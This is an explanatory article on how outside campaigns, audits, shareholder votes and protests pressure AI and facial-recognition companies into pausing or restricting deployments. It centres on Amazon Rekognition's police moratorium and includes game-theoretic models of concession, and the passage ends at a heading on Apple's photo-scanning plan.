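# Outside pressure on AI companies: when campaigns stop or change a deployment

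## Private politics, outside stakeholders and AI deployments

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready for use and who may use it. Some outsiders with an interest in those decisions object directly to the company, such as a user whose chatbot gave harmful advice, a publisher whose books were used as training data, or a campaign group that wants to stop a release. Sometimes the company then pauses, restricts or changes the product, though no law requires it to.

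Researchers who study business and politics call this kind of pressure *private politics*, meaning attempts to change a firm's conduct by pressing the firm directly. *Public politics* works through legislatures, regulators or courts instead.

The distinction comes from David Baron, a political economist at Stanford's business school. In *Private Politics* (Baron 2001), "private" means that neither side relies on law-making or the courts, and "politics" has roughly its usual meaning of people trying to get their way over others who want something else. The paper models four parts of such a conflict: the contest between activist and firm for the public's sympathy, each citizen's choice of whether and when to join a boycott, the bargaining that ends the boycott, and the arrangement that governs the two sides afterwards. Courts usually don't enforce that arrangement, so if the firm drifts back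 to its old practice, the activist may have to start the campaign again.

*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) gives the example of Greenpeace's 2000 campaign against Coca-Cola's use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate, in its drinks machines. Greenpeace called a boycott in the run-up to the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola was sponsoring, instead of lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban. It also offered the public a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap to paste on the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would phase the gases out by the 2004 Games.

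In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, Baron (2001) attributes an activist's power over a firm to the possibility that the public will take the activist's side. This explains how Greenpeace could have power over Coca-Cola despite buying little from it and selling it nothing. The article also distinguishes three reasons a firm may spend money on a social cause: it expects to profit, it is altruistic, or an activist has threatened it. These motives can look identical from outside, so when a company announces that it has changed course, it is hard to tell why.

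Private and public politics overlap. Balsiger (2014), in *Managing Protest*, points out that activists press firms when they are making no progress with governments, and that firms regulate themselves to avoid legislation. Firms also turn to the state for help against their critics. In many US states, legislators under pressure from the farming industry voted for bills against secretly filming animal abuse.

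Lawsuits against AI companies are hard to classify as public or private politics. Writers who sue over training data are using a court, so the suit is public politics by Baron's definition. But if the company settles, the settlement is a bargain between private parties, who negotiate it with a possible court ruling in mind. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI systems without separating public from private politics. It counted lawsuits and complaints to regulators together with protests and media campaigns, so its results apply only partly to private politics.

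### Who presses the company

The broadest definition of a stakeholder, which Freeman (1984) made standard in *Strategic Management*, is anyone who can affect, or is affected by, a corporation's pursuit of its goals. Freeman's list includes customers, suppliers, environmentalists, employees and government. An *outside stakeholder* is a person or group, other than the firm's management and staff, that is affected by or concerned with the firm's conduct. Government agencies would also fit this narrower definition, but they are better kept separate because they can compel a firm to act.

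Users are the most numerous outsiders, but each has very little power. Rights holders own the copyright in text, images or music that a model learned from or can imitate. Investors own part of the company and can vote at its meetings. Advocacy groups often act for other people. Pi and colleagues found them supporting individuals whom a system had harmed, and representing whole populations when the harm was too diffuse for any one person to attribute to anyone. Journalists supply facts that the others lack. When the New York police denied any institutional relationship with Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, investigative reporters contradicted them.

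Researchers who test models can show that a safeguard fails, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. This applied even to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. According to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited the institute and several private organisations to try to break the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. Three months later, Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of testing before another release for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

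Management research also sorts stakeholders by whether they trade with the firm, a distinction that *Managerial Conflicts of Interest* (2026) treats as well established. *Primary* stakeholders are those that do, namely customers, suppliers, investors and staff, while *secondary* stakeholders, such as campaign groups and the press, do not. In practice, a customer can stop paying the firm, whereas a campaign group has to persuade someone else to withdraw something, which is another form of Baron's point about public support. A stakeholder can also move between the categories. For example, a newspaper that objects to a developer's use of its archive is a secondary stakeholder, but it becomes a primary one, as a supplier, when it signs a licence.

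Employees know more about a company than outside activists do, and depend on it more. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?*, following the management scholars Briscoe and Gupta, uses these two factors to place activists on a spectrum. *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* (2024) adds that employees have access to a firm's internal politics and can mobilise colleagues more effectively than an outsider could. They also risk losing their salary. In a summary of research on LGBT+ activism, the business school NEOMA describes a division of labour in which insiders blow the whistle and hold the organisation to its commitments, while outsiders monitor it and expose inaction. When both groups press the same company, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a change.

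Regulators can issue orders and fines, which outside stakeholders cannot, but these powers have limits. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, and the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that they have no jurisdiction over a US firm with no European presence. Pi and colleagues even class regulators in that position among those who contest AI "from below". Still, when a company changes its product because a regulator ordered it to, the change is a result of public politics, regardless of who made the original complaint.

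### The usual tactics

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, describe a campaign as a demand together with a promised reward for meeting it and a threat of harm for refusing. These are the usual ways of making the demand or carrying out the threat:

- An open letter states a demand or a warning in public, over the names of people whose standing gives it weight.
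- In a boycott, customers stop buying or using a product until the firm changes its conduct.
- An audit is a systematic test of a product by someone outside the firm, who can publish the failures.
- A complaint reports a particular harm and asks for a remedy.
- A protest brings people together, often outside the firm's offices, to show how many object and to attract cameras.
- A shareholder resolution puts a proposal to the vote of the company's owners at their annual meeting.

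Some of these tactics can count as either private or public politics under Baron's distinction. A complaint to the company, for example, is private politics, but it becomes public politics if sent to a data protection authority. In *Through the mud or in the boardroom*, Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox found that social movement organisations rely on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors prefer lawsuits and shareholder votes. The harm to the firm varies with the tactic. SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, lists lost earnings, a lower market value, legal and public-relations fees, and demands on managers' time, and notes that some tactics also draw in the media and regulators.

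A tactic can help activists even when it fails to achieve its stated goal. Environmental activists put a resolution to BP's annual meeting asking the company to phase out oil and gas production. It won 7 percent of the vote but, by Baron's account, drew a good deal of public attention. Baron suspected that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked, though nobody had data on all the attempts. He also warned against measuring private politics by counting campaigns. Many firms adjust their policies early to avoid becoming a target, much as Congress rewrites bills because it expects a presidential veto, and these changes leave little evidence for researchers to find.

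Companies also face pressure outside organised campaigns, from everyday criticism in the media and on the internet. Breitinger and Bonardi argue in *Private Politics Daily* that researchers have neglected this criticism and concentrated on large efforts such as consumer boycotts. That is a large omission for AI products, because a developer may change a chatbot after a user posts a screenshot of a bad answer, even if the user made no formal demand.

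### Dangerous capabilities

The stakes of releasing a model depend on what it can do. A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model that could cause large-scale harm. A model can have such a capability before anyone has been harmed.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering and also worked out how to exploit many. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times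 without catching the problem.

Repairing software takes the same skill as attacking it. Much of the argument about a model with that skill is therefore about who should get access to it, which is a question about deployment.

### How a model reaches people, and whether it can come back

*Deployment* means making an AI model, or a feature built on it, available for use. A model is stored as a file of trained parameters, called weights. In most commercial deployments, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users send requests to those computers. Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends mainly on who has the weights.

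Developers usually use a model internally before they release it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to look for flaws for weeks before the April announcement. A developer can stop internal use at any time, but outsiders seldom know enough about it to ask the developer to stop.

The next wider form of deployment is access for selected customers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to launch partners that included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) later put the number at about 150. Anthropic said at the start that it did not plan to make this model generally available. Since October 2026 it has run three tiers of access to its most capable models for security work, and security teams apply for the tier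 that suits them.

General release opens a model to anyone who signs up, but a company can also offer the same model under restricted access. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. The public version has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, on average in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The restricted version lacks some of those safeguards. A company can therefore tighten or loosen a deployment considerably without changing the model itself.

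Many people encounter AI as a feature of another company's product, such as an airline's customer-service chatbot or the software an employer uses to screen job applicants. Both the firm that supplies the system and the firm that offers it to the public may be able to withdraw it, and each can say the other is responsible. Workday, which sells screening tools, argued in court that it only provided software and that employers were responsible for any discrimination. The court rejected the argument, but Pi and colleagues still found that the case was hard to resolve because responsibility was spread over so many clients.

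A developer can switch off all of these quickly, at least technically. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that, to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer. The government later lifted the order, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). This was public, not private, politics, but it shows how fast a hosted model can be withdrawn and restored. Withdrawal stops further use but does not undo what people have already done with the model.

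A contract can prevent a company from withdrawing a service even when withdrawal is technically possible. Google's agreement with the Israeli government for Project Nimbus, a cloud computing programme, bars the company from withdrawing its services. Pi and colleagues judge that this made employee protests against the project ineffective.

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the model's weights, so anyone can copy them and run the model on machines the developer doesn't know about. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such models, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standards. It also states that users can get around the built-in safeguards by further training or crafted prompts, and that nobody can recall the models after release. A campaign against an open-weight release therefore has to succeed before publication.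 Afterwards, the developer can apologise or hold back its next model, but it can't withdraw the one it has released.

Open-weight models also limit what anyone gains by restraining a hosted model. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, a capability that one company withholds today will be available in a downloadable model within about a year, unless the developers of open models also withhold it. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would spread before long, possibly to people not committed to deploying them safely.

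## What counts as a deployment changed by outside pressure

A campaign group that announces a victory over a company usually claims both that the company changed a deployment and that pressure caused the change. Outsiders can often check the first claim against the company's announcements and terms of service. The second is much harder to support because it depends on what the company would have done without outside pressure.

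### Grades of concession

A *concession* is a change in a firm's conduct that meets all or part of a campaign's demand. Companies under pressure do one of six things, listed here from the largest change to none:

- In a permanent withdrawal, the company stops offering the system and has no plan to bring it back.
- In a pause, it stops for a fixed period or until some event, such as the passing of a law.
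- In a restriction, it keeps the system running but bars certain users or certain uses.
- In a redesign, everyone keeps access, but the company retrains the system or adds a filter so that it behaves differently.
- A promise commits the company to a change at a later date. Coca-Cola's answer to Greenpeace was of this kind.
- A statement that changes nothing may express concern or defend the product. It isn't a concession, though it can look like one in a headline.

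The order is only approximate because scope also matters. A worldwide pause can affect more people than a permanent withdrawal from one small market. Each grade also needs a date, since a pause can end or be extended.

A company may also make a small concession to end bad publicity while keeping most of the deployment in place. Pi and colleagues list "strategic concession" and delay among the six ways organisations respond to critics of their AI systems, alongside denying harm and avoiding scrutiny.

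### Five checks before crediting outsiders

1. The demand came before the decision. The date of the decision matters here, not the date of the announcement, because a company may settle on a change weeks before it tells anyone.
2. The timing fits. A change soon after the pressure rose is better evidence than a change at some arbitrary point in a long campaign. If activists protest every month for years, any change at all will come shortly after a protest.
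3. The change matches the demand. If campaigners asked for something specific and unusual, and the company did exactly that, coincidence is unlikely.
4. Rival explanations are weaker. The company may have been obeying an order, dropping a product that sold badly, or reacting to its own tests.
5. Comparable firms acted differently. If a company that nobody pressed, or that had less to lose from bad publicity, made the same change at the same time, the cause was probably something that affected both.

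Ruling out other explanations is usually the hardest part, because outsiders rarely see a company's reasons. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) used public sources to study 40 algorithmic systems that critics wanted their owners to abandon. They suspected that some owners also had motives missing from those sources, such as shareholder pressure or financial projections.

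The checks can also miss real influence. A firm that changes its policy early to avoid becoming the target of a campaign, which Baron thought common, fails the first check. Saying that outsiders "caused" a change can also mean either that they determined whether the company changed course at all, or only when it did.

### Rekognition and the campaign against it

Amazon's Rekognition is a cloud service that analyses images and video. It can compare a face with a database of faces and return the likely matches. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, published documents about Amazon's sales of the service to police. ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* describes two customers. The city of Orlando was searching for people in footage from its surveillance cameras. The sheriff's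 office in Washington County, Oregon, had built an app that let deputies compare any image with 300,000 faces.

On 22 May about 40 organisations wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking the company to "take Rekognition off the table for governments" (Human Rights Watch, 2018). They objected to government surveillance as such and did not complain about the software's accuracy. Making Rekognition more accurate would therefore not have met their demand, and might have made the surveillance more effective.

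Accuracy became an issue in the campaign two months later. In *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) reports that the ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and used Rekognition to search it for the face of every member of Congress. The test, which cost $12.33, wrongly matched 28 members to arrest photos. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress.

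The ACLU's test result depends on Rekognition's confidence threshold. Suppe (2018) explains in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* that the ACLU left the threshold at its default, which counted any match with at least 80 percent confidence. A higher threshold would have returned fewer matches, both correct and incorrect. So the test shows what a police officer who never changed the settings could expect, but it is weaker evidence about an officer who chose them carefully.

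By then, Snow writes, nearly 70 civil rights groups, more than 400 academics and more than 150,000 members of the public had asked Amazon to stop providing face surveillance to governments. Amazon employees and shareholders had asked too, so the pressure did not come only from outsiders.

### What the accuracy audits changed

Researchers had already shown that public tests could make companies improve this kind of software. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photo. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women most often, with error rates of up to 34.7 percent, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8 percent.

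The two researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. IBM released a new version of its system in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in a study known as Actionable Auditing, adding Amazon and a smaller company called Kairos. The table gives the gap in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each system classified worst and best.

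| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | not measured | 31.4 |

Amazon's system made no errors on lighter-skinned men and misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women. IBM's and Face++'s systems had roughly the same error rates before anyone publicly named the companies.

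This is unusually good evidence that outsiders caused a redesign. The new versions came out within about six months after the audit, and they improved most for darker-skinned women, the group on which the systems had done worst. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they released their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start.

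The companies' fixes were limited. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers in which the system had more than 99 percent confidence. The follow-up audit counted every answer and found an error rate of 17 percent. The test also measured how well systems guess gender, whereas police match faces against a database. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019, many still produced far more false matches for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones.

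The audits therefore led three companies to improve a product, but the coalition wanted Amazon to stop selling one, which Amazon refused to do for two more years.

### From refusal to moratorium

Shareholders brought two proposals about Rekognition to Amazon's annual meeting in May 2019. One would have barred sales of face recognition to government agencies without the board's approval, and the other asked for an independent study of the threat to civil liberties. GeekWire calculated that the sales ban won 2.4 percent of the vote and the study 27.6 percent. The board opposed both, and Bezos controlled about 16 percent of the shares. Amazon said it had received no reports of police misusing the tool, according to BBC's *Amazon defeated Rekognition revolt by a large margin*.

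Investors asked for the study again the next year (Open MIC, *AMAZON Rekognition Resolution 2020*, 2020). At Amazon's annual meeting on 27 May 2020, shareholders rejected two proposals for reports on how customers used, or might misuse, "certain technologies" (Amazon, *Form 8-K*, 2020). Each proposal won about 32 percent of the vote, a slight rise in support from the year before.

Two days before that meeting, a white police officer in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck. Protests against police violence spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software. IBM then shut down the service that had given customers access to it, so this counts as a permanent withdrawal.

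Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Organisations that use the service to find trafficking victims and missing children could continue. Amazon said it had been advocating stronger regulation and hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". The post mentioned neither the protests nor the ACLU. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that Amazon did not say why it was acting now.

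Campaigners disagreed about what they had won. In an ACLU statement welcoming the pause, Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of Northern California said, "It took two years for Amazon to get to this point" (ACLU, 2020). Ozer also argued that the threat would not disappear in a year, as My TechDecisions reported, and wanted a moratorium until the dangers had been dealt with. Other advocacy groups called the announcement a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

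### How much the campaign explains

*Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, by the digital rights group Access Now, credits the decision to years of pressure from civil society groups and investors, and to research by Buolamwini and Raji. The demand came two years before the decision, but this is weak evidence that the pressure caused it, because almost any decision Amazon made after such a long campaign would also have followed the demand.

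The timing suggests that the protests prompted Amazon's reversal. Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud division, had defended police use of Rekognition as recently as February, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. Amazon reversed its position 16 days after Floyd's death and two days after IBM's letter. The campaign itself had changed little in those weeks, except that the campaigners had lost a shareholder vote.

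Amazon met only part of the coalition's demand. The coalition had wanted governments in general to stop using Rekognition, including the agencies that track immigrants. Amazon stopped only police use, and Courthouse News (2020) reported that the company did not answer questions about whether federal agencies were covered. The protests were about police, so Amazon's choice matches them more closely than it matches the 2018 letter. But the campaign partly shaped the form of the concession, a moratorium. The ACLU had been calling for a moratorium on police face recognition since its test in July 2018, although it had addressed that call to Congress.

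Outside pressure is not the only possible explanation for Amazon's decision. Nobody had ordered Amazon to stop, and it cited no tests of its own. Poor sales are harder to rule out, since the ACLU could not establish how many governments had bought the service. The most serious alternative is that Amazon expected legislation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition* reported that Democrats in Congress were preparing a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of face recognition and banned it on body cameras. A company that expects a law has reasons to stop first and ask for a say in the rules. Amazon's post is consistent with this explanation, and Congress is the only reason it gives.

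Comparison with other firms also weakens the case that the campaign changed Amazon's policy. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on police use of face recognition in the same month, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a national law. The campaign over police sales had concentrated on Amazon, yet IBM moved earlier and went further. If that campaign had been decisive, Amazon should have moved before IBM. All three companies faced the protests, the prospect of legislation, and several years of published research on errors in face recognition.

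One good piece of evidence for what the campaign achieved without the protests is a later Amazon proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before a vote. Amazon wrote that it had reviewed its legal terms for police in early 2020, before the moratorium, and had consulted both civil society groups and police customers. The new terms required certain disclosures about police use. Amazon had an interest in looking responsive to its shareholders, so this account needs some caution. If it is accurate, two years of pressure had led Amazon to set rules for police customers, but it still meant to keep selling to them.

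Most likely, the protests led Amazon to stop police use of its face recognition in June 2020, and the campaign had made that an obvious response. Without the ACLU's disclosures, few people would have known that Amazon sold the technology to sheriffs, and the company could have answered the protests with a donation or a statement. It would probably have published its new rules and kept selling if the protests had not happened. The protests were also outside pressure, but they were not a campaign in the sense of a stated demand to a named firm, and no activist could have planned them.

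### What remains of the moratorium

In May 2021, with its one-year moratorium about to expire and no federal law in place, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021). The largest protests were long past, so they can't fully explain the extension. Inertia may have helped, because a company has to announce and defend a decision to resume sales but attracts little notice by leaving a moratorium in place.

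The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still included the moratorium, but it covers only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may use the feature to look for missing persons. A separate clause requires "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations to have a trained person examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and to publicly describe how they use the system. Either Amazon expects some agencies other than police departments to use the feature, or it is keeping the rules ready for when the moratorium ends.

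Outsiders have struggled to determine whether Amazon keeps to these terms. When the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the moratorium, that the disclosure showed no violation, and that the service has many features unrelated to faces. Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a British lawsuit that the company had sold face recognition to UK police. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon denies letting police use the face comparison feature.

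The newest dispute is over military use. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* says the military uploaded them to analyse them with Rekognition, but that the leaked documents do not tie the tool to any particular arrest. The upload would not break the published moratorium, which covers only police use, though it would have broken the ban on government customers that the coalition asked for in 2018.

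Amazon's cloud division responded that it could not see what customers run on its service. If so, the company would also struggle to notice a police department that ignored the moratorium. A group called Amazon Worker Intifada has since started one petition for staff and another for the public. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026) lists an end to such sales among the group's demands.

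Congress has had six years to act instead of one. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that lawmakers were again proposing a moratorium on federal biometric surveillance in September 2026. Amazon's concession began as a one-year pause on all police use and is now a restriction with no end date and several exceptions.

### Clearview AI, a company with no shoppers

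Clearview AI sells police a face search engine built from photos copied off the web. Its critics raised many of the same objections as Amazon's critics, but Clearview kept selling to police in June 2020 and afterwards. Its biggest concession in the United States came from a lawsuit the ACLU brought under an Illinois privacy law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to offer its database to most private companies, but it kept its police customers outside Illinois.

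An obvious explanation is that Clearview has no consumer brand, whereas Amazon sells to millions of households. Hardly any member of the public buys from Clearview, so shoppers can't boycott it, and a bad reputation among them doesn't reduce its sales.

IBM does not fit this explanation well, because it sells mainly to businesses and governments yet gave up more than Amazon did. How much each company depended on police customers explains all three cases better. Face recognition was a small part of what IBM and Amazon sold, so either could drop police customers without much damage, while Clearview would have lost most of its business. Three companies are too few to separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

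### Why successes alone mislead

To judge whether a tactic works, researchers need to study losing campaigns as well as winning ones. Suppose activists run 100 campaigns and win 10, and 9 of the 10 winners and 81 of the 90 losers began with an open letter. The share is 90 percent in both groups, so the letter made no apparent difference, but someone who studied only the winners would conclude that open letters work.

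Rekognition allows this kind of comparison within a single company. In May 2019 the campaign had a coalition, a damaging audit, sympathetic staff and a shareholder proposal, but Amazon made no concessions. A history that worked backwards from the June 2020 moratorium would list all four as reasons for it. They may have been necessary, but they were clearly not enough to produce a moratorium on their own.

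Failed campaigns are harder to find, because a company that ignores its critics makes no announcement. Johnson and colleagues deliberately looked for them. Of the 40 systems they studied, 24 had been abandoned by their owners and 16 were still in use. The 60 percent abandonment rate can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases partly for variety and for how much public information existed. A complaint that a company ignored and no journalist covered was unlikely to enter the sample.

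## The cost of conceding against the cost of holding out

When Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition, its critics' demand had barely changed, but Amazon stood to lose more than before by refusing it. The decision fits two theories of private politics, one from economics and one from sociology, in which a firm gives in when it expects to lose less by conceding than by holding out.

### The activist's offer

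The economic theory is a formal model that Baron and Diermeier published in 2007. It has two players, an activist and a firm, and the firm has a profitable practice that the activist wants to change. A campaign runs in four steps:

1. The activist chooses a firm as its target.
2. It makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, setting the demand, the reward (public praise, for example) and the threatened harm.
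3. The firm accepts or refuses.
4. The activist delivers the reward or the harm.

The firm accepts if its profit after the change, plus the reward, is at least as large as its present profit minus the harm. In other words, it accepts if

*cost of the change ≤ reward + harm*

The activist therefore asks for the largest change any firm would make to gain the reward and avoid the harm, since asking for less would waste leverage.

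The activist doesn't know what kind of firm it faces. With probability *p* the firm is responsive, meaning that it makes the calculation above. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses any offer. The activist therefore has to deliver the reward only if the firm is responsive, and carry out the harm only if it is recalcitrant. When the firm will probably give in, a threat takes fewer of the activist's resources than a promise, because the activist will probably have to keep the promise but not carry out the threat.

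Baron and Diermeier work through an example in which the reward costs the activist α times its square and the harm costs β times its square. Each unit of change is worth γ to the activist and costs the firm η. The best campaign is then:

- reward = γ / (2αη)
- harm = *p*γ / (2βη(1 − *p*))
- change demanded = (reward + harm) / η

Suppose α, β, γ and η all equal 1. If the firm has a 50 percent chance of being responsive, the activist offers a reward of 0.5, threatens a harm of 0.5 and demands one unit of change. If the chance is 80 percent, the reward stays at 0.5, but the threatened harm rises to 2 and the demand to 2.5 units.

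The activist therefore demands more from a more responsive target. It demands less when rewarding or harming the target is harder, and when change costs the firm more, because the same leverage then produces less change. If the internet has made it easier to damage a company's reputation, campaigns should have become both more ambitious and more hostile.

The same reasoning predicts that activists will target responsive firms that would lose a lot by fighting, and will choose issues on which the public strongly supports them. This helps explain why campaigns rely more on threats than on promised rewards, since activists pick the firms against which threats work best. Rewards also make the objectionable business more profitable, which can attract investment into it.

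### Acting early, looking tough and fighting back

A firm that expects a campaign can change its practice before anyone demands it. In the worked example, the activist would leave the firm alone if it made an early change *p*/2 times as large as the one a campaign would demand. With *p* at one half and the four constants at 1, the early change is a quarter of a unit instead of a whole unit. The activist accepts less because a campaign is expensive and may fail. The firm also gains, since it loses 0.25 by changing early but would lose 0.5, after counting the reward, by giving in to the campaign.

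A firm has little reason to reform early unless it trusts the activist to stay away afterwards. The activist could treat the improved practice as a new starting point and demand more, which economists call a hold-up problem. But activists who run many campaigns have a reason to keep their word, because firms won't settle with an activist known for coming back.

Firms are more likely to reform early when several of them could be the target. An activist who can run only one campaign will choose the firm that offers the best prospects, so each firm can escape by reforming a little more than its rivals. Baron and Diermeier compare the result to an auction in which firms bid reforms to be left alone. This competition can change an industry more than a campaign against any single firm would, even if nobody trusts the activist's promises. It also gives the firms a reason to act together, for example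 by agreeing on a common standard, so that they don't have to outbid one another.

A firm can also defend itself with a reputation for toughness. Activists demand less from a firm they expect to refuse, so a firm that is willing to concede may pretend to be stubborn, perhaps by publicly rejecting small requests it could easily meet. An AI company's statement that it will not give in to pressure is therefore weak evidence of what it will do under more pressure.

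A firm can also fight the campaign, for instance by spending money on lawyers and publicity. In this version of the model, the campaign's chance of success is

*θh / (θh + f)*

where *h* is the harm the activist threatens, *f* is how hard the firm fights and *θ* is public support for the campaign. If *θ* is 1 and *h* equals *f*, the chance is one half. Doubling public support raises it to two thirds without any extra effort from the activist. The protests of June 2020 probably did something like this for the campaign against Amazon.

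A responsive firm concedes at once if it trusts the activist not to raise the demand afterward. Otherwise it fights, even over a demand it could meet. Campaigners who announce that a concession is "only the beginning" may please their supporters but make the next company less willing to concede.

### Luders's four types

The sociological theory comes from Joseph Luders, who studied how targets of the US civil rights movement responded to it, covering businesses in a 2006 article and political authorities in a 2010 book. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, explain that earlier research had mostly looked for the causes of success in the movements themselves, such as protest size. Luders looked at the targets instead and separated two costs. The *concession cost* is what a target loses, or expects to lose, by doing what the movement asks. The *disruption cost* is what the target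 loses from the movement's actions if it refuses.

Each cost can be high or low, which gives four types of target:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: refuses firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Clearview AI depended on its police customers and had no shoppers to boycott it, and it behaved like a resister. An AI company that was a conformer would follow the rest of the industry, since neither conceding nor holding out would cost it much.

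In Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm compares the cost of conceding with the cost of holding out, then accepts or refuses. The most useful addition to this model is the vacillator, a firm for which both costs are high and nearly equal. A small piece of news can change which cost is greater, so the firm may announce a restriction, relax it and bring it back within a year, even if its managers' views haven't changed.

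Luders (2012), in *Local Struggles*, argues that targets estimate the costs of conceding and of holding out from their own exposure to the movement and from what they expect third parties to do. Shopkeepers in the segregated South who served Black customers, for example, risked losing white ones. An opposing movement can thus raise the cost of conceding.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an AI feature earns its developer 40 million dollars a year, and a version without the use critics object to would earn 30 million. Restricting the feature would then cost 10 million a year, and withdrawing it would cost 40 million. Campaigners threaten a boycott, and the company estimates a 20 percent chance that it would do 60 million in damage. The expected cost of holding out is therefore 12 million.

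The company restricts the feature, because 10 is less than 12, but won't withdraw it. Campaigners who had demanded withdrawal would get a partial concession, which they might reasonably call a victory or a defeat.

If rivals offered the unrestricted version and took another 5 million of the company's business, restriction would cost the company 15 million, and it would refuse both restriction and withdrawal. Its critics would have to raise the chance of serious damage above 25 percent to get the restriction. The chance would have to exceed two thirds to get a withdrawal, even if rivals gained nothing from it. The critics could also press the rivals to adopt the same limit, which would bring the cost of restriction back down to 10 million.

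The calculation assumes that restricting the feature ends the campaign. If the restriction only halved the risk of serious damage, from 20 percent to 10, the company would spend 10 million to save 6 million and would do better to refuse. A company may therefore reject a compromise it could afford because it expects the critics to carry on. A likely law would make conceding more attractive by adding to the cost of holding out.

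### Apple's plan to scan photos

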